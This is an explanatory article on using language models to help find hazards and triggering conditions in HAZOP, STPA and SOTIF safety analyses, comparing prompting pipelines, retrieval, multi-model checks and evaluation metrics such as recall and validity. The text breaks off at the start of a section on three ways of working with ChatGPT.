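# Language models as generators of hazards and triggering conditions that human analysts missed

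## How hazards are listed by hand, and what the lists leave out

Hazard identification is the stage of safety engineering when analysts write down what could go wrong with a system before anyone uses it. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that, in a bad enough environment, leads to a loss. Examples are an overfilled tank and a car approaching a vehicle its sensors have not detected. Engineers design alarms, interlocks and tests for the hazards on the list. These protect against an unlisted hazard only by luck, and nobody can prove a list complete. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call this stage the weakest link in risk assessment in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*.

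Since 2023, researchers have used language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to add entries to written hazard analyses and collections of dangerous driving scenarios. Whether a model can find what people missed depends first on how people make these lists and what they tend to leave out.

### HAZOP

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began in the chemical industry. A team of five to eight people, including designers and staff who will run the plant, works from a drawing that shows every pipe, valve and controller. They divide the drawing into nodes, usually one pipeline or vessel each, and apply a set of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each node. Each guideword describes a deviation from the intended operation. For example, "more" applied to flow means high flow. The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it, and whether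 the existing safeguards are enough. If they are not, the team records a recommendation and assigns it to someone.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), the Australian state's official guidance, include an example study of an invented refinery that distils kerosene from waste solvent. These three rows come from that study, slightly shortened.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
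|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, feed line to the column | High flow | Flow controller fault | Column floods and stops operating | None | Independent high-flow alarm |
| C1, condenser | Reverse flow | Condenser and column cool after shutdown | Column sucks in air | None | Consider a nitrogen purge |
| Hot-oil circuit | Contamination | Moisture enters through a vent | Water turns to steam and explodes | None | Nitrogen supply, steam vents, no dead legs in the pipes |

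In the top row, the controller on the feed line fails and lets too much liquid into the distillation column. The level rises and the temperature falls. The reboiler, which heats the column, makes up the lost heat until it reaches its capacity. The liquid then floods the reboiler's outlet line and the column stops. Nothing in the design would warn the operator, so the team recommends an alarm and assigns the job to the instrument engineer.

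The steam explosion is less obvious. The vent in that row exists only because the team had decided, two rows earlier, to add a surge tank that gives the hot oil room to expand. That fix created a new hazard, which the team caught because somebody had added "contamination" to the usual parameters of flow, level, pressure and temperature.

According to the NSW Department of Planning, guidewords ensure that the questions cover every conceivable departure from the design intention. The same guidelines acknowledge that the answers still depend on what the people in the room know and on whether the drawing is up to date. The worked study covers only normal operation, and its fictional team records by exception, writing down mainly the deviations with significant consequences. If someone later compares a machine's list with the minutes, a hazard missing from the minutes may therefore be one that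 the team discussed and dismissed.

### STPA

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts model a system as control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to an actuator, the actuator changes a physical process, and sensors report back. Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in five steps in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They added the fifth step themselves for automated driving.

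*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic emergency brake on a test robot. The paper analyses the brake by other means, but the brake's parts fit the five steps well, which makes it a convenient example.

1. Write down losses and hazards. The loss is injury or damage. The robot has two hazards: it cannot stop before it reaches an obstacle, or it brakes for an object that is not there.
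2. Model the control structure. Four lidars (laser scanners) feed a map of the surroundings. A collision detector looks for the nearest object on the map and commands the brake when that object comes closer than a minimum safe distance.
3. Find the unsafe control actions (UCAs), commands that lead to a hazard because the controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for the wrong duration. Here the detector might give no brake command with an obstacle ahead, give one on a clear road, give it too late, or release the brake before the robot has stopped.
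4. Describe loss scenarios, the stories that explain why a UCA would occur. The lidars might see the obstacle only when it is already too close, for instance.
5. Name the triggering conditions in the surroundings that would set such a scenario off. Heavy snow shortens the range of the lidars. Fog droplets can look like solid objects.

"Too late" has an exact meaning for this robot. With speed v, response time ρ, greatest acceleration a and assured braking deceleration b, the minimum safe distance is

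d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b.

At the robot's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², d comes to about 40 metres. Heavy rain, the third condition on the robot's list, works differently from snow and fog. The lidars detect the obstacle and the command arrives at 40 metres, as designed, but the wet road no longer allows a deceleration of 5 m/s². If it allowed only 3 m/s², the same formula would require 57 metres.

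Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards, since the analyst has to write them down before the method can begin. In their own example they took one hazard, too little distance between an automated car and a pedestrian, and thought of two behaviours that could produce it: the car does not brake to a standstill, or it steers out of its lane towards the pedestrian. From these they derived 14 UCAs. If they had forgotten the steering, the analysis would have missed every UCA, loss scenario and triggering condition associated with it, and no later step would have recovered them.

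### SOTIF and triggering conditions

Car safety engineers traditionally focused on faults. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, they list hazardous events in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and rate each for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether anyone could still avoid the harm). Expósito Jiménez and colleagues applied these ratings to their brake. They gave heavy snow a severity of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 and the lowest exposure grade they used. They gave every case a controllability of 3, the worst, because the robot has no backup operator.

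But the lidars in the snow work exactly as their maker built them. Harm that occurs without a malfunction falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which has a separate standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, explain its central idea as a causal chain. The system has a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in its specification or a limit on what its hardware and software can do. A specific condition of the scenario, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency. The system's reaction then contributes to hazardous behaviour, and in the surrounding traffic, that behaviour leads to a collision.

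Their example is a cruise control that follows the car in front by radar. The radar's field of view is too narrow for bends. On a straight road, the system keeps its distance. On a curve, a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane lies outside the field of view. The radar detects it late, so the car brakes late and hits it from behind. The slower vehicle on the curve is the triggering condition, and the narrow field of view is the insufficiency. An engineer who studied only the radar or only the road could easily miss the combination.

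Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether a scenario is hazardous and whether they know of it. Before anyone thinks of the slow vehicle on the curve, it is in the unknown hazardous area. Once an analyst writes it down, it is known and hazardous, and when the designers fit a wider radar, it becomes known and safe. The fourth area, unknown and safe, holds scenarios that nobody has thought of but that the car would handle.

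Under the standard, as summarised in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers test components and whole vehicles against the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. For highly automated vehicles, driving the distance that the usual calculation requires is not feasible. It is therefore attractive to identify unknown scenarios through desk analysis, and one way to try this is to use an outside source of ideas.

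### The operational design domain

The maker of an automated car states an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the car should work, including types of road, weather, speeds and other road users. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the ODD mathematically. Attributes A₁ to Aₙ describe the world, and each has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The product D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ then contains everything a vehicle could meet. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the part of the product in which all of them are true. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is below 60 km/h.

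The specification does not mention smoke, perhaps because the car has no sensor for it, because the designers believe it harmless, or because nobody thought of it. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute missing from the specification can take any value. If smoke is added as a fourth attribute, with the values "smoky" and "clear", each point in the three-attribute domain splits into a smoky one and a clear one, and the specification allows both. A proof that the car is safe for every combination of road type, pedestrians and speed would presumably have assumed clear air, so it would not cover the smoky points.

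Longer specifications also leave conditions out. Conrad and Schildbach set limits on temperature, wind, road friction and the bank angle of curves for their motorway planner, but do not mention fog or low sun. This is defensible for a planning module, because they assume it receives correct sensor data. A carmaker who used the same table for a whole vehicle, and treated every unlisted condition as allowed, would be allowing it to drive in fog and low sun.

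*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) treats omissions the opposite way, with a restrictive definition under which the ODD contains only what the specification names. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), on farm machinery, also excludes unmentioned attributes, but once the specification mentions an attribute, the ODD includes all of its unmentioned sub-attributes. If the specification mentions tractors, for example, the ODD includes tractors of every colour and engine power until somebody narrows the entry.

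The restrictive reading is safer in principle, but it helps less in actual driving because a car must detect that it has left its ODD before it can react. Shakeri's rule for monitoring the ODD compares the specification with sensor measurements, so it cannot detect a condition that no one listed and no sensor measures.

### How much human analysts miss

The clearest evidence on omissions comes from separate teams analysing the same system, because comparing their lists shows what each team missed. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes such a case in defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to compete for equipment on a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, their analysts had similar qualifications, and they spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety work. One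 independent auditor matched the two hazard lists halfway through the competition, and another matched them at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 46 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 40 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 64 | 46 |
| Missing from contractor 1's list | 18 (28%) | 6 (13%) |
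| Missing from contractor 2's list | 24 (38%) | 5 (11%) |

The missing hazards included ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration, which only contractor 1 listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only contractor 2 listed. Some of the gap at the halfway point arose because the two designs differed and because matching the entries took judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. The lists converged as the work matured and some optional enhancements were dropped, but each contractor's final list still lacked more than a tenth of the hazards that the two had found between them. If the teams searched independently, the overlap between their lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23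 of the 35 shared hazards, and two hazards were negligible on one list and catastrophic on the other.

Caseley and colleagues also report older experiments by Suokas, who compared several techniques with one another and with accident records. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that turned up in the experiment and that it could in principle have found. It found 71% of the hazards in accident reports. The lower figure seems more informative, since accidents happen whether or not an analyst imagined them, though accident reports are also incomplete. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

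Another natural experiment occurs when a chemical company runs the same process at several sites and each site does its own process hazard analysis (PHA), the family of methods that includes HAZOP. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) compared the HAZOPs for two such processes and found that a hazard was as likely to be recognised by only one site as by all of them. Plants that look identical on paper rarely are, so a few of the hazards that only one site listed may reflect real differences between the sites.

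The best counter-evidence comes from the European ASSURANCE project, in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Some worked backwards from a feared accident, some forwards from deviations as in HAZOP, and some from checklists. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. However, the teams shared documents, a site visit and a set of agreed assumptions, and the coordinators based the comparison on the teams' own reports, so it could not reveal an event that all seven had missed. The result is still consistent with the others, because it shows competent analysts agreeing on major events such as a tank rupture while differing on how they might start.

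Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most process hazard analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. The figure is a consultancy's own and deserves some caution, but a study confined to normal operation, like the New South Wales example, would leave this gap. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, drew on accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, where Kaszniak worked, and traced undetected and unappreciated hazards to continued misapplication of the methods. In 2025 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a list of ten common misses, including forgetting to ask where a relief valve discharges and documenting too little about previous incidents.

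### Recall, validity and added coverage

Many of these gaps come from limits in a team's knowledge, and earlier software did not fill them. Elhosary (2024) reviewed a decade of automated HAZOP and found that the tools lacked a comprehensive knowledge base for detecting hazards. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write a plausible answer to almost any instruction, including one to fill in a HAZOP row. That text covers far more industries, machines and past accidents than any team of eight has worked with, so the model might suggest a hazard that no one on the team has encountered.

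Testing this requires separating three questions, as the example of the two defence contractors shows. Researchers compare a model's list with an expert-written reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model also produces. If contractor 2 had been a language model and contractor 1's halfway list had been the reference list, recall would have been 22 of 46, or 48%. This seemingly poor score gives no credit for the 18 other hazards the model would have listed.

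Those 18 items might be nonsense or the most useful in the study. To measure validity, the share of the model's items that are correct for the system analysed, someone who knows the system has to check each item. Any of the 18 that turn out to be real are added coverage, meaning hazards that the model listed and the human analysts did not. A model that reproduced a faultless reference list word for word would score 100% for both recall and validity, but the engineers would gain nothing from it. A shared blind spot, a real hazard missing from both lists, would not lower recall, validity or added coverage.

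## How a language model is made to produce a hazard list

The simplest way to get a hazard list from a language model is to describe the system and ask for one. Researchers have also built longer procedures, in which a program asks the model many narrow questions, uses its answers in later questions, gives it documents, or compares the output of several models.

In all of these methods, a hazard can reach the list because the method enumerates a combination that the model must address, because a supplied document mentions the hazard, or because the model produces it from general knowledge. Enumeration covers only the parts of the system that someone has described, and documents contain only what someone has written down. General knowledge has neither limit, but nobody can predict what it will cover.

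### A single request

A prompt, the text that a user sends to a model, can be as short as "list the hazards of this machine", but researchers usually add more. *ARGOS* (2026), a study of home robots, uses a single-request prompt as a baseline. The prompt gives the model the role of a safety engineer, describes what the robot can do, and provides a short starting scenario. It then requests a story in which a hazard occurs, with one sentence on the mechanism. A longer version adds an instruction to break the robot's task into small actions and simulate them one at a time before answering.

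Apart from the facts in the prompt, everything in the answer comes from the model's general knowledge, and nothing makes the answer cover any particular component. If it has no entry for the gearbox, a reader cannot tell whether the gearbox is safe or was overlooked. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, also finds in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* that free-form answers vary in structure, are hard to trace back to the inputs, and are difficult to review systematically.

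Users often try to improve the output with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFARI* on nine recent models, using cases from industrial HARAs. Each prompt contained a driving situation, a malfunction (the car produces drive force that nobody requested) and three similar past cases. The model had to describe the resulting hazardous event and rate its risk. Writing out the reasoning generally made the descriptions fit the scenario less well and made the severity and controllability ratings less accurate. Of the events to which engineers had assigned a safety level, the models wrongly rated 41.0% as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 14.9% without written reasoning.

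The experiment does not show whether written-out reasoning helps a model come up with more hazards, because every prompt already contained the malfunction and the situation. It does give a reason not to assume that reasoning helps, since the models' main failing in the descriptions was leaving out context that mattered for the hazard, even though the prompt included it.

### One question per guideword

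Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, split the request along the lines of STPA. Their system was a water heater with a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer. They began by giving ChatGPT a description in four parts:

1. the names of all the elements;
2. the relationships between them, in short template sentences, one for every arrow in the control diagram;
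3. assumptions, such as the range of temperatures of the incoming water;
4. the hazards, each in one sentence, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C.

They wrote "dangerous event" instead of "hazard", because the model might have learned other definitions of that word.

Each question combined a control action, a guideword and a dangerous event. For example, one question asked whether the controller could overheat the water by sending the heater its signal too early. The six guidewords were "provided", "not provided", "too early", "too late", "stopped too soon" and "applied too long". The simplest heater has one control action and one dangerous event, so it needed six questions. Versions with valves and a heat exchanger needed 28 and 44.

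In this design, the method determines what is examined, and the model draws on its knowledge to answer the questions. Every guideword is applied to every action on the diagram. But, as in STPA done by hand, the questions cannot reveal an action or a hazard that the analysts left out of the description.

Diemert and Weber narrowed the search further by ending the description with a statement that there were no other dangerous events. In trial runs without that statement, ChatGPT had suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. The statement suited their study of unsafe control actions for hazards they had already defined, but an engineer looking for forgotten hazards would want to leave it out.

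The same technique works for controllers that are not machines. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) treated the data scientists who maintain a piece of software as a controller, and their changes to its language models as a control action. Their checklist covered what would happen if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. They found language models effective at working through it. The less obvious step, putting the data scientists on the diagram, came before the checklist was used.

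### Passing results from step to step

In a pipeline, a program sends the model a series of prompts and inserts its earlier answers into later prompts. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early pipeline for HARA, built with OpenAI's GPT-4 by a team from Volvo Cars, the driving-software company Zenseact and two universities in Gothenburg. The team tried it on a function that steers a car around an obstacle. They chose this function over emergency braking because less information about it was public, so the model's training text was less likely to include a finished analysis.

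The only input was the item definition, which describes the function and how it interacts with the driver and the surroundings. The model then received six prompts.

1. List the malfunctions of the function.
2. Invent 20 different road geometries, varying the number of lanes, the shape, the slope and features such as bridges.
3. Take each malfunction with each geometry and expand the pair into detailed scenarios that could lead to harm. This prompt includes a generic list of objects and road users and of the paths they might take.
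4. Rate the severity of the harm and give a reason for the rating.
5. Write a safety goal for every event with a severity above zero.
6. Sort the events into four groups, by whether the function failed to act or acted when it should not have, and by whether the severity was low or high. Pick the five most representative events in each group.

In the third step, the program enumerates every pair from two lists, so ten malfunctions, for instance, would give 200 pairs. But the model wrote both lists in steps 1 and 2, so the pairs cover only what its general knowledge supplied there. If it omits one malfunction, 20 pairs are missing. By design, nobody intervenes until the end, when the reviewer would have to notice that those pairs are missing from the finished table.

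The last step also makes it harder to find hazards that human analysts missed. It selects 20 events for being typical, and a hazard that experienced engineers overlooked is likely to be unusual. Nouri and colleagues present the result more modestly, as a "version zero" that the pipeline can deliver in less than a day for engineers to correct and expand.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python library for engineers who have already written the losses and hazards and drawn the control structure. The program sends the model an image of the diagram, the losses and hazards, a short explanation of the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) and a few examples, and requests a set number of UCAs (50 in the trial). An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds others, and the program then uses a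 second prompt to request loss scenarios in the same way. The library links each item to the items it came from, so an engineer can trace a loss scenario back to a hazard and a loss.

Sending the whole diagram lets the model consider connections that a prompt about a single control action would leave out. Requesting many unsafe control actions (UCAs) in one answer also takes fewer prompts and should reduce repetition. However, the user chooses the number of UCAs rather than deriving it from the system. As Raeisdanaei and colleagues note, a small system with 20 control actions has 80 combinations of action and UCA type. If each UCA covers one combination, a request for 50 leaves at least 30 unexamined, and the output does not show which ones.

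Their trial, on an aircraft's wheel brakes, also shows how strongly a supplied list can affect the output. The prompt listed several hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios involved hazards from outside the brake example, such as a satellite being unable to send its data.

Fraunhofer IKS proposes an alternative to one-shot prompting in which an engineer checks the output between steps. In the first phase, the engineer writes a short description of the system, and the tool derives requirements, which are statements of what the system should do. The engineer corrects these before the second phase, in which the model proposes hazards from the corrected description, guided by hazard categories like those in safety standards. The engineer then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. In the third phase, the tool suggests values for severity, exposure, probability and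 avoidability, and uses them to calculate the level of protection each hazard requires.

All three routes are available here, since the categories provide some enumeration, the reviewed description supplies facts about the system, and general knowledge fills in the candidates. An error in the description is also easier to catch in the first phase than after it has affected a hundred hazards. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Hillen, Helten and Reich, 2024) describes a tool that involves the engineer further. The engineer takes part in every decision, and the model contributes arguments, examples and proposed ratings.

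Researchers have built similar pipelines for HAZOP. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined several prompts, worked examples and chain-of-thought reasoning to analyze a portable drinking-water unit. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report a workflow that fills in about 200 worksheet rows, from deviation to recommendation, in 20 minutes. They intend the rows as a draft for experts, and an expert who spent one minute on each would need more than three hours to read them.

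### Supplying documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds passages from documents to a prompt. A program cuts the documents into pieces and stores them in a searchable form. For each query, it finds the pieces that seem most relevant and sends them to the model with the query. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes such a system for deriving car safety requirements.

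Standards and earlier analyses give the model the field's vocabulary and hazards that other engineers have already recognised. The search for the right passage in these documents usually starts from a short question. According to the conference abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, Fraunhofer IKS's Hazard Identification Tool uses hypothetical document embeddings, in which the model writes an imaginary answer and the program looks for real passages that resemble it. An imaginary answer usually resembles a technical document more closely than a question does, but it may direct the search towards hazards that the model would have named anyway.

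The abstract reports that, in a small case where people and machines share manufacturing work, the method produced a better hazard list than an off-the-shelf model and required less work from experts than a traditional workshop. The list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. The institute's related assistant for the three phases is also at an early stage, and Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* page calls it a proof of concept.

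Design documents can supply details of the particular plant. In *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and Schweidtmann (2025) convert the kind of drawing that a HAZOP team works from into a graph of items and the connections between them. A program can then retrieve the relevant part of the graph when an engineer asks about the plant in ordinary language. The researchers name HAZOP as a future application.

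*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, published by the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes a workflow that writes HAZOP rows. The workflow can draw on piping diagrams, operating procedures, inspection reports and a computer model of the process. It simulates equipment failures on copies of the process model and attaches the results to the rows. A simulation can therefore reveal a consequence that appears in none of the documents, but only for a failure that the workflow generates. If the plant has a vent that is missing from both the drawing and the process model, neither retrieval nor simulation will add it to the study. Equinor requires a competent HAZOP team to check the worksheet, including the boundaries between nodes.

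### A second model as critic

Some systems have a model review a draft before a person sees it. *Aegis* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides the safety analysis of an automatic emergency brake among roles, each with its own prompt. A "functional safety manager" drafts the HARA. A "functional safety expert", whose prompt calls it more professional than the manager, criticises and revises the draft, and a third role plans the tests. In the fullest version, a "researcher" retrieves passages from standards and earlier cases, and a "revisor" applies experienced engineers' comments on previous outputs.

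All these roles ran on one model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and telling it that it is an expert gives it no new facts about brakes. The critic may notice a contradiction or use knowledge missing from the draft, but a hazard that Qwen-Max cannot produce in any role can only come from the retrieved passages or the engineers' points. Shi and colleagues report that the expert role made the HARA more accurate and that retrieval and reflection made it more comprehensive. However, their human graders scored the safety requirements and test cases, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the hazards.

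The critic's behavior may also matter. Das, Elgedawy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Operational Safety via Agentic Dialogue Hazard Identification Analysis*, examined whether a conversation between several model-driven agents improves on a single answer. With GPT-4.1, constructive discussion gave higher recall than adversarial debate. This is plausible because a strict critic that removes weak suggestions will sometimes also remove a correct one that looks odd.

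### Merging the lists of several models

Another approach is to run the same analysis on several models, which may have learned different things, and compare the results. The program must then match entries that describe the same hazard in different words, which the auditors of the two British defence contractors had to do by judgement.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, first matched entries by their identifiers. The models had used different names for the same controllers, and the program reported total disagreement. The replacement compares words. It removes common words such as "the" from entries a and b, which leaves two sets of words, T(a) and T(b), and calculates

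J(a, b) = |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. The program pairs the entries with the highest scores first and accepts a pair if J is above 0.4.

Scoring entries by the words they share can give wrong matches. "Brake released before car stops" and "brake released after car stops" share four of the six distinct words between them and score 0.67, so the program would treat a dangerous event and a harmless one as the same. "Car still moving when braking ends" describes the dangerous event again but scores only about 0.1 against the first entry. Tetteh and colleagues found that comparing the meaning of sentences matched 43 to 61 percentage points more of the losses, hazards, UCAs and constraints. They treat that figure as an upper bound.

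How the engineer uses the matches matters more than the formula. Keeping only the entries on which models agree would remove some errors, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of using several models. That rule would have kept only 22 of the 64 hazards in the defence contractors' halfway lists. Tetteh and colleagues instead report disagreements to the engineer, which keeps the entries that only one model produced and leaves a person to check them.

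### Constitutional Meta-STPA

The matching procedure is part of a larger tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, which Tetteh and colleagues published in July 2026. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that the program adds to the prompts, such as a rule against inventing safety standards. The tool is called "Meta" because some of these rules came from applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves.

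The user supplies a description of the system and a list of candidate control actions. The user can also add a starter pack of common losses, hazards and controllers for a field such as cars or medical devices. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Record the model and its settings, with digital fingerprints of the description and the rules, so that someone can later trace how the analysis came about.
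2. Have the model write the losses, then the hazards, then the control structure.
3. For every controller, every one of its control actions and every one of the four UCA types, create an empty slot.
4. Have the model fill each slot with a UCA or with a reason why that type is not applicable.
5. Create a further slot for each UCA and have the model fill it with a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent the UCA.
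6. Run eight automatic checks on the result.
7. If the user has named other models, repeat the analysis with them and compare the lists.
8. Save the analysis. Produce a PDF or send an email only if the checks find no errors or an engineer enters a written justification for overriding them.

The third step distinguishes the tool from a request for 50 UCAs, because the program determines which combinations the model must address. If controller c has n(c) control actions, there are 4 × Σ n(c) slots.

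Suppose the control structure for an emergency brake contains two controllers. The brake controller can apply, hold and release the brakes. The warning controller can sound an alarm, tighten the seat belts and cancel the alarm. Each of the six actions has four types, which makes 24 slots. The four slots for "release the brakes" might look like this.

| UCA type | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The brakes stay on after the danger has passed, and the car blocks a motorway lane |
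| Provided when unsafe | The brakes release while a pedestrian is still in front of the car |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The brakes release just before the car has come to a standstill |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable: release is a single command without a duration |

A hurried analyst might have written only the second entry. The model also has to fill the first slot, and a reviewer can challenge the reason it gives in the last.

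A filled slot may still contain a poor entry. In one analysis of the tool itself, the model Claude Opus 4.8 filled 156 slots and marked none as not applicable. Some of those UCAs may be padding, since a few actions probably resemble the release command above. A slot can also be wrongly marked as not applicable. When another model's answers for eight slots arrived incomplete, the program marked those slots as not applicable. The log records this, but someone reading only the table could assume that the eight combinations had been examined and found harmless.

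The automatic checks examine form, so they do not settle such questions. They look for defects such as missing UCA types, vague wording, doubtful references to standards and constraints without a responsible controller. A well-written UCA about a valve that the plant does not have could pass them all.

The written rules also reduce faults such as invented citations and skipped types of unsafe control action. On 20 requests designed to provoke such faults, the 21 rules written for safety analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general list of principles for AI behaviour made almost no difference. Tetteh and colleagues have not yet compared the tool's hazards with those of practising safety engineers, so the higher score is little evidence that the tool finds hazards the engineers would miss.

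Tetteh and colleagues call the enumeration complete "by construction", which is correct for the slots. But the slots are derived from the control structure, so a controller missing from that structure has none. The emergency brake example omits the driver, who can press the accelerator, steer and switch the system off. Including the driver would raise the number of slots from 24 to 36, and one of the new slots would cover pressing the accelerator when it is unsafe to do so. In some cars that cancels the emergency braking, perhaps with a pedestrian ahead. Without the driver, the tool would fill all 24 slots and its completeness check would find nothing wrong.

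In this tool, the model draws the control structure from the user's description and candidate actions. The published counts suggest that the size of the analysis can depend heavily on that step. Given the same description and rules, GPT-4o produced an analysis with 48 slots and Claude Sonnet 4 produced one with 248. At four slots per action, GPT-4o must have listed 12 control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 must have listed 62, yet both analyses were complete by construction. Tetteh and colleagues also described one system at three lengths without changing its components. The versions of 66, 227 and 490 words led to 60, 48 and 80 slots, respectively.

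A model can split one action into several or invent a controller, so the larger structure is not necessarily better. "Complete by construction" means complete relative to the control structure that a person or model has drawn. The tool's interactive mode lets an engineer correct that structure before the program creates the slots. A missing driver is much easier to add then than to notice in a finished table.

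## Comparing machine lists with finished expert analyses

The most direct way to test a model's hazard list is to compare it with one that experts have already finished. Researchers have done this for HAZOP, STPA and car HARAs, with scores from 19% to 100%. Differences between the models explain only part of that range, because the researchers counted different things.

### Recall, precision and F1

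A model could reach perfect recall by listing every hazard imaginable, so researchers usually pair recall with precision, the share of the model's items that match something on the reference list. F1 combines the two. If the reference list has a items, the model's list has b items, and m of them match, then

recall = m / a, precision = m / b, and F1 = 2m / (a + b).

F1 is high only if recall and precision are both high. In the earlier example of the two defence contractors, a is 46, b is 40 and m is 22, so recall is 48%, precision is 55% and F1 is 51%.

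Precision can differ widely from validity, although the two look similar. If all 18 of contractor 2's unmatched entries were real hazards, validity would be 100% and precision would still be 55%. An analyst who listed all 46 reference hazards and 54 other real ones would get an F1 of only 63%, while a copy of the reference list would get 100%.

### Similar worksheets, few valid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA and Gemini on a complete HAZOP. Each model received the same piping diagram and prompt, and wrote dozens of pages of worksheets, which the researchers compared with an expert worksheet. All four models had an F1 above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning correct in what they described.

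F1 most likely measured text similarity, because these two figures cannot both describe whole scenarios. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so an F1 of 86% requires a precision of at least 0.86 / (2 − 0.86), or 75%. If F1 had counted whole scenarios, at least three quarters of the models' scenarios would have matched the experts', and at least half of those matches would have been invalid. The experts' worksheet presumably did not contain that many invalid scenarios.

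HAZOP entries can easily have similar wording, because everyone working from the same drawing names the same pumps, valves and deviations. For the refinery's feed line, an expert might write, "Flow controller fault sends high flow to the column and the column floods." A model might write the same sentence but end it with "empties". Twelve of the 13 words match, so a score based on shared words gives 92% for recall, precision and F1. But the model's row is wrong, and an operator who believed it would watch for the opposite problem.

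Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet on average. At the validity rates in the study, about 7 to 13 of these would be correct, and a HAZOP team would have to find and delete the rest. LLaMA produced a worksheet for about one US cent, so nearly all the cost would be the experts' time.

The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, which are instructions to people rather than changes to equipment. In the refinery study, the team addressed high flow with an independent alarm. A procedural safeguard would be to tell the operator to check the level regularly, which helps only if the operator checks in time.

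### Three ways of working with ChatGPT

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison for STPA in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. They used ChatGPT on two systems for which human analysts had already published UCAs. One was an automatic emergency brake, and the other was a system that adjusts customers' electricity use to what the grid can supply. They divided the work between people and ChatGPT in three ways:

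- **One-off simplex:** the engineers name the system and the method, and ChatGPT does the whole analysis.
- **Recurring simplex:** the engineers request one step of STPA at a time but do not correct the answers.
- **Recurring duplex:** after each step, the engineers revise the answer using their own knowledge and build the next question on the revised version.

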